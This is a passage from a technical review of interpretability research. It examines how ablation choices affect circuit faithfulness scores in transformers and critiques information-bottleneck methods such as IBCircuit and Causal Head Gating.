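Murphy's method gives a well-defined quantity for each head, but only in a model trained to keep that quantity low. The heads of an ordinary vision transformer have no z, and their training didn't discourage them from transmitting unnecessary detail. We therefore can't infer from these results how compressed those heads are.

Researchers also can't easily match heads in a model trained with the penalty to heads in a model trained without it. At β = 10 and β = 4, the repetition signal was in the last layer. At β = 1, the most similar head was in the seventh layer, and the match was weaker. Murphy also compared all four active heads at β = 4 with the fourteen at β = 1 and found few strong similarities. Since the heads' roles change this much between two penalised models, they could easily differ again in a model trained without a penalty.

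One could instead freeze an ordinary model and train only the encoders and decoders. This would add noise after training, as researchers have done to select circuits in a trained language model. It would measure the least information a head could transmit without hurting the model's performance. That minimum is perhaps closer to the head's causal role than I(X;T) is, but the head may currently transmit far more.

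Redundancy is another reason to be cautious about applying results from compressed models to ordinary ones. The penalty counts duplicated messages twice, so models trained with it probably have fewer backup heads of the kind that keep some ablation effects small in GPT-2 small. Even if transmitted information predicted ablation effects in Murphy's models, it might predict them considerably less well in an ordinary transformer.

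## How far a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the ablation

Researchers can validate a compression measure only against a stable causal measure. Ablation is the usual choice, but its results depend on details that papers often mention only in passing. The same circuit in the same model can keep 87% of the model's performance under one ablation and appear to outperform the full model under another.

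### The choices in an ablation experiment

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation, apart from the metric:

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test of the indirect-object circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the units | Heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| What to replace | A unit's whole output (a node), what one later unit receives from it (an edge), or a path from input to output | Nodes |
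| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, the value from another prompt, noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only some | All except those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Destroy information in a normal run, or restore it in a run on an altered prompt | Destroy |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

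The difference between ablating nodes and ablating edges matters because researchers often describe a circuit by its edges but test it by ablating nodes. Suppose a circuit consists of heads A, B and C, with connections from A to B and from B to C. Ablating all the nodes outside the circuit leaves the direct connection from A to C intact, although that connection isn't part of the circuit and edge ablation would remove it.

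The score also depends on the direction of the intervention. A researcher can run the model on a normal prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit, or run it on an altered prompt and copy in the circuit's activations from the normal prompt. Both test whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. The second test is often easier to pass, because the copied activations come from a run of the intact model and their effects can travel through components outside the circuit.

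### Three published circuits under other ablations

Miller and colleagues first varied how the indirect-object circuit was tested. When they ablated edges instead of nodes, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit gave the right name a wider margin over the wrong one than the full model did. This happened even though the edge-level test matches the published description of the circuit better than the original test did. Replacing activations with those from single prompts, instead of an average over prompts, lowered the scores, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores.

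Scores were higher when the name that occurs twice came first in the prompt ("John and Mary", where John is repeated) than when it came second ("Mary and John"). Scores also rose steadily as more prompts were averaged to produce the replacement activations. Wang and colleagues had averaged about seven per sentence template.

The score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated from averages or for each prompt and then averaged. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's average. But it recovers 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, and those percentages average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues compared averages. When Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages for each prompt, they got substantially higher scores. Some prompts had percentages in the tens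 of thousands, which can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits and the denominator is close to zero. Even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to about 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model's average logit difference while producing too large a difference on some prompts and too small a difference on others.

Some later work uses another formula. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as

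[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is the metric, C the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. For the indirect-object circuit, m(C) is 3.10 and m(M) is 3.56. If ablating everything left a logit difference of 0, the score would be 0.87, as before. If it left −2, the same circuit output would score 0.92.

The two other circuits were just as sensitive to the ablation. One completes Python documentation in a small attention-only model. Miller and colleagues write that its discoverers, who resampled nodes, might have trusted it much less if they had resampled edges, and more if they had used mean ablation on edges. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, later tested this circuit with resampled edges and found that it gave the full model's answer on only 34% of new prompts, compared with 99% for the indirect-object circuit.

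The last circuit helps Pythia 2.8B recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy fell to 0% when Miller and colleagues switched from mean to resample ablation. Guessing would give 33%, which is roughly what the model got with everything mean-ablated. Resampling did worse than guessing because the replacement activations came from a prompt about a player of a different sport, so they supported a wrong answer. The original work aimed to locate where recall happens, not to find a complete circuit, so this result doesn't refute it.

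Faithfulness scores also depend on the ablation in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for the documentation task in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B that work when the ablated edges carry activations from an altered prompt, but score 0.00 under mean ablation. One in Llama-3.2-1B still scores 0.92 under mean ablation.

Ablating nodes rather than edges can raise or lower a circuit's faithfulness score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt. Keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, rather than only the selected edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. For the indirect-object circuit, by contrast, the more permissive test had given the lower score. No simple correction would therefore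 make node-level and edge-level results comparable.

### What each replacement deletes

Replacement values differ in what they remove and what they add. For example, a head might write 6 along some direction when the answer is Mary and 4 when it is John. Later components use the shared part, 5, to tell that a name should come next, and the deviation from it, +1 or −1, to decide which name.

| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
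|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Which name, and the sign that a name comes next | A value that later components may never have received in training |
| Mean | 5 | Which name | The sign that a name comes next |
| Resample | 6 or 4, from a random prompt | The link between this prompt and the output | The wrong name, half the time |
| Counterfactual | The value for the same sentence with unrelated names | Which of the two names | The place, the grammar and whatever else the two prompts share |
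| Optimal | The constant that harms the model's predictions least | Which name | Any fixed signal that helps |

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, while mean ablation suits one who takes that as given and wants to know how the model selects the name. The mean also depends on which prompts are averaged. Replacing activations with their average over ordinary web text would remove most of the signal that a name comes next, because most web text doesn't call for one.

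Miller and colleagues demonstrate this dependence on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt, so the edge is necessary under zero ablation but not under resampling. The model therefore has two "true" circuits, one for each ablation. Three automated methods had seemed to recover the true circuit imperfectly, because earlier researchers had defined it by zero ablation and searched for it by resampling. When Miller and colleagues resampled edges both to define the circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

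In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson begin by asking the more precise question of how well the model could have done without a given component. They call an ablation total if the replacement does not depend on the prompt. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total, but counterfactual ablation is partial because its replacement still depends on the prompt's wording.

A replacement can do harm in two ways. Deletion removes information that later components need. What Li and Janson call spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or confuses it with a combination of signals it never met in training. Optimal ablation keeps spoofing low by searching for the best constant a*:

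a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the component always outputs a

Li and Janson replace a component's output with a constant, starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent to reduce the loss, which measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the full model's. No total ablation can do less damage than the best constant, because the damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from the constants it might produce.

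A comparison of the methods covered every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. For the median component, optimal ablation had 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation, 17.7% of resampling's and 11.1% of zero ablation's. Most of the effect measured by the older methods therefore came from spoofing, in which the replacement value passes misleading information to later components.

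After any total ablation, the replacement carries no information about the prompt, so each of these methods removes all of the component's I(X;T). Yet their effects typically differ by a factor of up to nine. A compression measure couldn't predict that difference, because the amount of information removed is the same every time. Zero ablation also removes the fixed part of the output. This part has no entropy over the task's prompts, so it adds nothing to I(X;T), but later components may depend on it.

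The ranking of components by importance also depends on the ablation method. Li and Janson ranked components by their effects under each method and compared the rankings with the one from counterfactual ablation. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. If a compression score ordered components exactly by their counterfactual effects, a study using counterfactual ablation would find a rank correlation of 1 and a study using zero ablation would find only 0.59, without either having made an error.

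Whole circuits show similar differences. The best 1,000-edge circuits under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The ablation method also affects how the hand-built circuit of Wang and colleagues compares with others. Under the older methods, an automated search found smaller circuits with 84–85% lower loss than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss.

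Optimal ablation has the clearest rationale for measuring the importance of a single component, but it is less clearly the right test for a circuit. The researcher fits the constants that replace everything outside the circuit to the task's own prompts, so the constants can supply whatever those prompts have in common. If the next word in every prompt is a name, for example, a circuit may look sufficient partly because the constants carry that information to later components.

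### Choosing between circuits of the same size

The choice of ablation affects how reliably faithfulness scores rank circuits, which a uniform shift in every score would not do. Geng and colleagues ran four automated discovery methods, with 30 random seeds each, on four tasks in pretrained language models. For each pair of equally large circuits from the same method, they determined which one better reproduced the full model's behaviour on 100 new prompts. The worse circuit had the better faithfulness score on 100 other prompts in 18.0% of pairs under resampling, 27.6% under mean ablation and 41.2% under zero ablation.

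Part of this pattern comes from the design. Geng and colleagues judged the circuits' behaviour under resampling, which favours faithfulness scores that also use resampling. Many of the mistakes were also small. Under resampling, the preferred circuit was worse by only 0.9 to 2 percentage points on average, depending on the discovery method.

In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues swapped components in and out of published circuits while keeping their size fixed. On a task of completing a range of years with a later year, zero ablation favoured the worse circuit in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points, while resampling did so in 4.4% of pairs.

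They attribute the errors to the unusual inputs that a circuit's components receive when everything else is ablated. To test this, they picked 100 pairs that the score had persistently ranked wrongly and restored the full model's signals on some of the ablated connections. They tried up to 50 combinations per pair and checked each success on new prompts. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The altered inputs can therefore cause a wrong ranking, but because the pairs were selected for persistent errors, the test doesn't measure how often this happens.

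### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can score well and still describe a task poorly if its components change from prompt to prompt or appear in every task. Li and Subramani tested for both problems. They scored every component on 1,000 prompts per task and defined the task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts.

The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's own circuit when the units were heads and MLPs, but only 3.9% when they were single MLP neurons. The neuron circuits were more specific to their task, however. Ablating a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 29.4 or 26.8 percentage points more than ablating another task's neurons, depending on the discovery method, compared with 0.7 or 5.4 points for heads and MLPs.

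Finding the same components across prompts didn't guarantee that they were important. On a Boolean logic task, the same heads and MLPs recurred, but ablating them did little more harm than ablating a random set. Ablating the neurons found for the indirect-object task left accuracy on that task unchanged.

The discovery method sometimes affected which components ended up in a circuit more than the task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two methods applied to the same task gave an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave 0.56. They used zero ablation, but their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation, so the circuits' lack of task specificity is unlikely to be a side effect of setting activations to zero. A compression score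 that predicts which heads belong to such a circuit might only be identifying heads that the model needs for almost every task.

### Error margins and causal assumptions

Most faithfulness scores come without an error margin. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes confidence sequences, which are intervals recomputed after every prompt. With 95% probability, all of the intervals contain the true average at once, so a researcher can check the results repeatedly and stop at any time. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance.

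The narrower of Asiaee's two versions tests each possible average with a bet that would be fair if that average were the true one. In that case, a gambler betting against it would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money. The interval therefore keeps only the averages against which the gambler's money is still below that level. After 2,000 prompts, the margin for indirect-object circuits was about 0.005, compared with 0.07 for a simpler method that ignores how much the scores vary.

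Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads by restoring their normal activations in a run on an altered prompt. This recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the logit difference. For the 13-head circuit, 102 prompts were enough to establish a recovery of at least 90%, and 357 were enough to establish at least 95%.

The circuit of three name-mover heads recovered 96.4%, although the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues kept only 87% in their test. The direction of the test can explain this difference. In the restored run, the name movers' outputs already contain the right name, so the heads that normally steer them are unnecessary. Ablating everything outside the three heads would instead remove the inputs they need. Asiaee also limits each prompt's score to between 0 and 1, which hides any recovery above 100%. The margin of 0.005 therefore applies only to this restoration test.

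Other results in the same work confirm this. Asiaee tested compressed versions of a digit classifier by swapping internal values between images and checking whether the original and compressed networks still agreed. For one version, agreement was 99.0% when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped and 68.9% when it had a 50% chance. In a comparison of metrics at the 50% level, one gave a fidelity of 0.674 and another 0.578, and their intervals didn't overlap. Asiaee acknowledges that confidence sequences can't establish whether a metric captures the right causal structure.

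Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability research neglects this question. In causal inference, identification assumptions are the assumptions that let a researcher draw a causal conclusion from data. A researcher running a patching experiment, for example, might assume that the intervention doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. If it does, the model's answer changes through a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use.

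One author coded ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation metric such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from those assumptions, and three did so partly. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section. They counted 19 to 26 papers that substituted a metric for the assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

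The larger audit is weak evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has a section on assumptions. The coders' agreement was also modest (a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 on substitution, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The argument doesn't depend on these counts. A faithful circuit can produce the behaviour under the researcher's ablation, but concluding that the intact model produces the behaviour that way requires further assumptions.

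### A component's own effect and its place in a circuit

A component's causal role can mean its own ablation effect or its place in a circuit. For a component c, a full model M and a circuit C, the corresponding quantities are

own effect = m(M) − m(M without c)

contribution to the circuit = m(C) − m(C without c)

Researchers measure a component's own effect by ablating it alone, so backup components can hide that effect. They measure its contribution to a circuit with everything outside the circuit ablated, so the result depends on which other components they included and what replaced the rest. A component that supplies the same signal on every prompt can have a large effect of its own under zero ablation but be left out of a circuit found with mean ablation, because the mean preserves its signal.

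Single edges often have little effect on their own. In *Circuit Condensation*, the median share of edges that mattered individually was 0% for indirect-object circuits in ordinary models. It rose to 15% after further training that concentrated the behaviour in fewer edges.

When a model can do without any one of many parts, the choice of which parts belong in the circuit is partly arbitrary. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their circuit extraction on fresh samples of the same kind of prompt. In Pythia 1.4B, two of the resulting circuits shared on average only 38.5% of the edges that appeared in either, although each recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found that two models seemed to use mostly the same attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but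 the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random.

No compression measure could predict a random tie-break, so comparing a measure with one extracted circuit would understate how good the measure is. Comparing it with the share of repeated extractions that include each head would give a more stable result. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping only the edges selected in most runs also raised accuracy by about 5 points.

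A faithfulness score is best used to compare sets of components under a stated ablation and task. With the prompts, replacement values, units, token positions and metric fixed, a researcher can check, for instance, whether the most compressed heads preserve a behaviour better than the same number of random heads. The score isn't a fixed property of any component. A head can seem essential under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation, even though its role in the model is the same in both experiments, because the two ablations remove different parts of its output.

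## Finding circuits with an information-bottleneck objective

If compression tracks causal role, a method that uses an information bottleneck to choose components should find faithful circuits. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) is such a method, and many of the circuits it finds are faithful. But only one of the two terms in its training objective concerns compression.

### How the gates select a circuit

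The method puts a noise gate on every attention head of an already trained model. The gate has the same form as the one Schulz and colleagues used on image classifiers:

ĥ_i = λ_i h_i + (1 − λ_i) ε_i

Here h_i is the normal output of head i, and ε_i is Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of that head's outputs over the current batch of prompts. A higher λ_i lets more of the output through. Schulz and colleagues fitted the gates separately for each image, whereas Bian and colleagues fit one λ per head for a whole task. GPT-2 small therefore needs only 144 numbers. The search takes four steps:

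1. Run the original model on the task's prompts and record its next-token probabilities.
2. Run it again with all the gates in place and measure how far the probabilities have moved.
3. Adjust every λ at once to reduce this difference plus a penalty for letting information through. Repeat for 1,300 epochs.
4. Rank the heads by λ and keep as many of the highest as the circuit is meant to contain.

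A second version gives each connection its own λ, so a head's output can reach one later component intact and another as noise.

Bian and colleagues give two practical reasons for this design. Activation patching usually tests components one at a time, which misses how they work together, while here each gate adapts to the state of all the others. The search also needs no altered prompts, which researchers otherwise have to design for each task. (Bian and colleagues do use altered prompts later, to score the circuits.)

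The method compresses the model as a whole and takes the heads with the highest λ as the circuit. These are the heads that the bottleneck compresses least, so the method treats heads as more important when they retain more information.

### Deriving the loss

The starting point is the usual bottleneck objective, with the noisy model C in place of a representation and the full set of normal activations G in place of the input:

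minimise −I(Y;C) + βI(G;C)

Y is the original model's output, so the target is the model's own answer even when that answer is wrong. Neither term can be computed exactly, so Bian and colleagues replace each with a bound.

For the first term, I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C). The conditional entropy H(Y|C) is at most the average cross-entropy between the original model's predictions y and the noisy model's predictions y_c. Cross-entropy is the KL divergence between the two plus the entropy of y, which gives

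I(Y;C) ≥ H(Y) − average of [KL(y ‖ y_c) + H(y)]

The published version of the bound leaves out H(Y). The inequality still holds because H(Y) can't be negative, but its right-hand side can never be above zero, so it gives no useful lower limit on the amount of information. The omission doesn't affect training, because neither entropy depends on λ, and raising the bound just means reducing KL(y ‖ y_c).

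For the second term, they use the same kind of upper bound as Murphy, with a head that outputs only noise as the reference. The loss is then

average KL(y ‖ y_c) + β × (KL divergence of the gated heads from pure noise)

In the experiments that select heads, β was 1.

### The argument for a compression term

Bian and colleagues justify the second term with a short proof. Let G_s be any part of the model whose activations are independent of the answer. The circuit depends on G_s and Y only through the model's activations, so by the data-processing inequality

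I(C;G) ≥ I(C;Y,G_s) = I(C;G_s) + I(C;Y|G_s)

Because Y and G_s are independent, knowing G_s can't reduce what the circuit reveals about Y, so I(C;Y|G_s) ≥ I(C;Y). It follows that

I(C;G_s) ≤ I(C;G) − I(C;Y)

The right-hand side is the bottleneck objective with β = 1, which is the same difference that the conditional entropy bottleneck penalises. Minimising it therefore limits how much information the circuit can contain about parts of the model that are irrelevant to the answer.

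The proof is sound, but independence from the answer is a poor test of irrelevance when there is synergy. Suppose the answer is Mary when two heads write the same sign and John when they write opposite signs, and each head is equally likely to write either sign. Each head is then independent of the answer, so it counts as irrelevant under the proof, although the model can't answer without it. A backup head carries the name, so it isn't independent of the answer, and the proof gives no reason to leave it out even though the model can answer without it.

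### An error in the printed compression term

For one dimension of one head, the divergence from pure noise is

−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² − 1] + λ²(h − μ)² / 2σ²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's output. The appendix derives this formula correctly and averages it over n terms. The last line of the derivation, which is also the version in the main text, then replaces the average with

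−(ln A)/n + (A² + B² − 1)/2n, with A = −Σ(1 − λ_i) and B = Σ λ_i(h_i − μ_i)/σ_i

Since every λ is below 1, A is negative and has no real logarithm. Removing the minus sign doesn't fix the formula, because the step also replaces a sum of logarithms with the logarithm of a sum, and sums of squares with squares of sums. For 144 heads that vary independently, the formula without the minus sign gives about 72 when every head outputs pure noise and about 0.5 when every λ is 0.99. The correct average gives 0 and 4.6 in these two cases. Without the minus sign, the formula would therefore reward opening the gates instead of compressing.

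A similar formula is correct in *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* (Seo, Kim and Park, 2023), which adds noise to the nodes of a graph, such as the atoms of a molecule, and then pools all the nodes into one vector. Its bound contains the logarithm of A = Σ(1 − λ_i)², which is positive. Pooling sums the nodes and their noise, so a single distribution describes the result. Attention heads, however, have different means and variances and sit in different layers, so each needs its own term. The IBCircuit formula may be a faulty adaptation of the graph version, since its appendix follows earlier work on graphs for its other proof.

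The experiments almost certainly didn't use the printed formula. Software can't take the logarithm of a negative number, and Bian and colleagues report that stronger compression lowered the average λ, as it would with the correct formula. So the error doesn't invalidate their results, but anyone reimplementing the method from the text should use the sum over heads.

### The penalty ignores what a head writes

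Even the correct penalty has a property that limits what it can reveal about compression. The noise takes its mean and variance from the same batch of prompts, so (h − μ)²/σ² averages exactly 1 over that batch. The average penalty per dimension is then

−ln(1 − λ) − λ + λ²

The head's activations have dropped out, so two heads with the same λ incur the same penalty whatever they write. This table compares the penalty with the information that gets through the gate for two imaginary outputs:

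| λ | Average penalty, nats | Transmitted if the output is normally distributed, nats | Transmitted if the output has two equally likely values, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 2.21 | 2.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 0.69 |

An output with two possible values can transmit at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information, but at λ = 0.99 its penalty is 4.6 nats. The penalty is still a valid upper bound on that information, but it measures how far the gate is open. A head that writes only a name therefore doesn't get a lower penalty for discarding the rest of the prompt.

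The differences between the final λ values must therefore come from the other term of the loss. A gate stays open when noise in that head would change the model's predictions enough to raise this term by more than it lowers the penalty. So λ is closer to the effect of gradually ablating a head, measured while the other heads are also noisy, than to an estimate of I(X;T).

### Results on GPT-2

Most of the experiments used GPT-2 small on two tasks, the indirect-object task and Greater-Than. Greater-Than uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 41 is correct. Its score is the total probability of the correct endings minus that of the incorrect ones.

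Bian and colleagues compared their method with three others. ACDC works backwards through the model and removes connections that make little difference to its output. Subnetwork probing, like their method, trains a gate for each component. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate ablation effects.

On the indirect-object task, IBCircuit recovered the heads of the published circuit better than the other methods. Its circuits also had the highest logit difference when they contained few heads. With more than 90 of the 144 heads, their logit difference fell behind but was still around 4. Bian and colleagues count a higher logit difference as better, but a circuit that exceeds the full model's logit difference is less faithful than one that matches it. Their other measure, the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the model, doesn't have this problem.

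On Greater-Than, ACDC recovered the published circuit better than IBCircuit did. IBCircuit's circuits were as faithful as ACDC's when they had more than about 70 heads, but less faithful when they had fewer. Bian and colleagues suggest that the task is harder for their method because it has many correct answers rather than one. This is a guess, and there is some evidence against it, because IBCircuit did better than ACDC and edge attribution patching on both tasks when the methods selected connections instead of heads. On Greater-Than, even its very sparse circuits had a score above 50% and a KL divergence below 0.15.

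The largest test used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and about 2.2 million connections. With 30,000 to 70,000 connections left (1.3–3.1%), IBCircuit had a higher logit difference than edge attribution patching on the indirect-object task.

### What each part of the loss contributes

The comparisons that bear on compression are the ones in which Bian and colleagues changed their own method:

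| Change | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No compression term | Indirect object | Slightly worse at recovering the published circuit |
| Compression term only | Indirect object | Much worse at recovering the published circuit |
| A sparsity penalty instead of the compression term | Greater-Than | Similar below 20 heads, much less faithful above |
| Gates that can close completely, instead of Gaussian noise | Greater-Than | Higher score below about 45 heads, less faithful above |

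Without the compression term, opening every gate minimizes the loss, because the noisy model then equals the original. The heads can therefore be ranked only by how quickly or how far their gates opened during training. This ranking was nearly as good as the full method's, so most of the information about which heads belong to the circuit came from the term that compares outputs.

The compression term alone does poorly, as expected from the formula, because the average penalty is the same function of λ for every head and so closes all the gates in the same way. Any remaining ranking mainly reflects the starting values. The term contains no estimate of I(X;T) that differs between heads, so the poor result isn't evidence that I(X;T) fails to identify important heads.

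The third comparison is the best evidence for the compression term. The sparsity penalty, taken from subnetwork probing, depends on the probability that a gate isn't fully closed. Bian and colleagues conclude that the mutual-information term better preserves the model's abilities. But since both penalties depend only on the gates, the advantage could come from the shape of the penalty function. The information penalty is almost flat near λ = 0 and rises without limit near λ = 1, which tends to leave gates at many intermediate values. A penalty that favours fully open or fully closed gates gives many heads nearly the same value, so a ranking among those heads means little. This would also explain why the sparsity penalty did comparatively well in the smallest circuits, where only the few most important heads need to be in the right order.

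The last comparison changed the gates rather than the penalty. Bian and colleagues set aside its result for small circuits because all the methods produced outputs far from the original model's at that size. That is reasonable if the aim is to preserve the model's behaviour, but researchers also find small circuits the easiest to interpret.

### Faithfulness is already in the loss

IBCircuit trains its gates to minimise KL(y ‖ y_c), which measures how far the partly ablated model's predictions are from the full model's and is therefore itself a faithfulness measure. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) trains its gates with the same divergence and calls it the "faithfulness loss". *SafeSeek* (2026), which searches for circuits behind a model's safety behaviour, uses that name for its own term for preserving the full model's predictions.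 Both methods add a penalty on the number or size of the open gates rather than a mutual-information term.

Concluding from IBCircuit's faithful circuits that compression predicts faithfulness would therefore be circular, because the method optimizes its gates to keep the output unchanged. Any penalty that closes gates gradually enough for the first term to keep the important ones open would also produce faithful circuits. To show that compression predicts faithfulness, a researcher would have to measure compression without using the model's output before testing the circuits.

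The evaluation is only partly circular, though. Before scoring a circuit, Bian and colleagues converted the gradual gates into a binary choice to keep or ablate each head. They replaced the excluded heads' outputs with activations from prompts with other names (or, in Greater-Than, with a start year ending in 01) instead of Gaussian noise. Faithfulness depends heavily on the replacement, so success with a different one is evidence that the gates found useful heads. Agreement with published circuits is further evidence, because other researchers found those circuits by other methods. But these results support the method as a whole, and most of its success on the indirect-object task came from the output term, according to the internal comparisons.

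Results from methods without an information term also suggest that much of the improvement over scoring components separately comes from training all the gates together. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, Haider and colleagues removed 76.4% of the heads, half of the MLP blocks and many single neurons, and the remaining circuit was right on 95.8% of prompts. Edge attribution patching removed only 19.4% of the heads, but its circuit got no prompts right. On Greater-Than, where IBCircuit struggled with few heads, Haider and colleagues' circuit kept 9 of the 144 heads and reached 99.2% accuracy. Their numbers aren't directly comparable with IBCircuit's, because the two groups measured performance differently and Haider and colleagues also trained on the task's correct answers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in models trained to have few nonzero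 weights, gates trained on the task loss plus a count of open gates gave much smaller circuits than attribution-based pruning at every level of loss.

Haider and colleagues also warn that if the replacement values are uninformative, such as zeros or averages, training gates of any kind may find components that compensate for the damage instead of the mechanism the model normally uses. They therefore use replacement activations from altered prompts that favour a wrong answer. IBCircuit's noise is centred on each head's average, so the warning applies to it. The risk is smaller with 144 gates than with one for every connection, because training has fewer ways to assemble a new solution.

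IBCircuit did badly when *S^3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for its own method on the indirect-object task and on predicting the last letter of an acronym. In GPT-2, the components IBCircuit selected didn't form a connected circuit for either task. In Llama 3.2 1B, its circuits had on average 7 components for the indirect-object task and 30 for the acronym task, and ablating them did not reduce accuracy. Ablating the components that activation patching chose for the indirect-object task reduced accuracy by 71% in GPT-2 and 59% in Llama.

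This test differs from the original in two ways. Zheng and colleagues let the methods choose among single MLP neurons as well as heads, which adds tens of thousands of candidates in GPT-2. They also removed the circuit from an otherwise intact model to test whether it is necessary, whereas Bian and colleagues had tested whether it is sufficient. A sufficient circuit can be unnecessary if other components can do the same job. The result is therefore a reason for caution about using the method on other models and finer units, but it doesn't refute the original findings.

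Zheng and colleagues suspect that the output term causes IBCircuit's failures. Their own method combines the KL divergence with a loss that rewards correct answers, and it became much worse at finding important components in GPT-2 when they trained on the divergence alone. If they are right, we can learn little about compression even from those failures.

### Causal Head Gating

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) also trains one gate per attention head, but without noise or mutual information. Each gate multiplies its head's output by a number between 0 and 1 before the output matrix. Rescaling by a nonzero number does not change exact mutual information, so a gate of 0.5 halves a head's output without removing any information from it, and only a gate of exactly 0 removes information.

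They train the gates on ordinary next-token prediction. This creates an ambiguity, because a gate can stay near 1 either because the head helps or because it makes no difference. To separate the two, Nam and colleagues first fit the gates without a penalty and then continue twice from that point, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0:

| Role of the head | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 |
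|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

The push to close gates comes from the function ln[G/(1 − G)], where G is the gate value, with the function's extreme values cut off. For mostly open gates, its slope is close to that of IBCircuit's average information penalty. The slopes are 11.1 and 10.8 at a gate value of 0.9, 4 and 2 at 0.5, and 11.1 and 0.3 at 0.1. The two methods therefore close open gates in much the same way, although IBCircuit derives its penalty from mutual information and the other method uses a function chosen to move irrelevant gates. They differ mainly for gates that are already almost closed.

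Nam and colleagues tested the roles on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks in mathematics, syntax and common sense. They switched heads fully on or off in order of score. Switching off facilitating heads lowered the probability of the correct text, switching off irrelevant heads barely changed it, and switching off interfering heads raised it. This check is partly circular too, because the gates had learned from the same kind of intervention and the other heads kept their trained gates. A comparison with causal mediation analysis, which patches heads between matched prompts, is a more independent check. Heads that mattered in that analysis had significantly higher facilitation scores, both when the model inferred a task from examples and when it applied abstract patterns.

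In another experiment, Nam and colleagues trained gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. They trained the gates to preserve performance when a prompt described the task in words and to destroy it when the prompt gave only examples, or the reverse. In one test, gates trained to preserve learning from examples were applied to turning singular nouns into plurals. Accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%. Other combinations separated the two abilities less cleanly, but the experiment shows that gates can isolate a fairly specific ability without any measure of information.

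The gates were much less stable when Nam and colleagues repeated the training from 10 random starting points. Across all tasks, 84% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one run. At most 1.5% of heads were facilitating in every run on syntax, compared with 18% to 38% on mathematics, depending on the model. Nam and colleagues infer that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. For the comparison with causal mediation, they therefore used each head's highest facilitation score over 10 or 20 runs.

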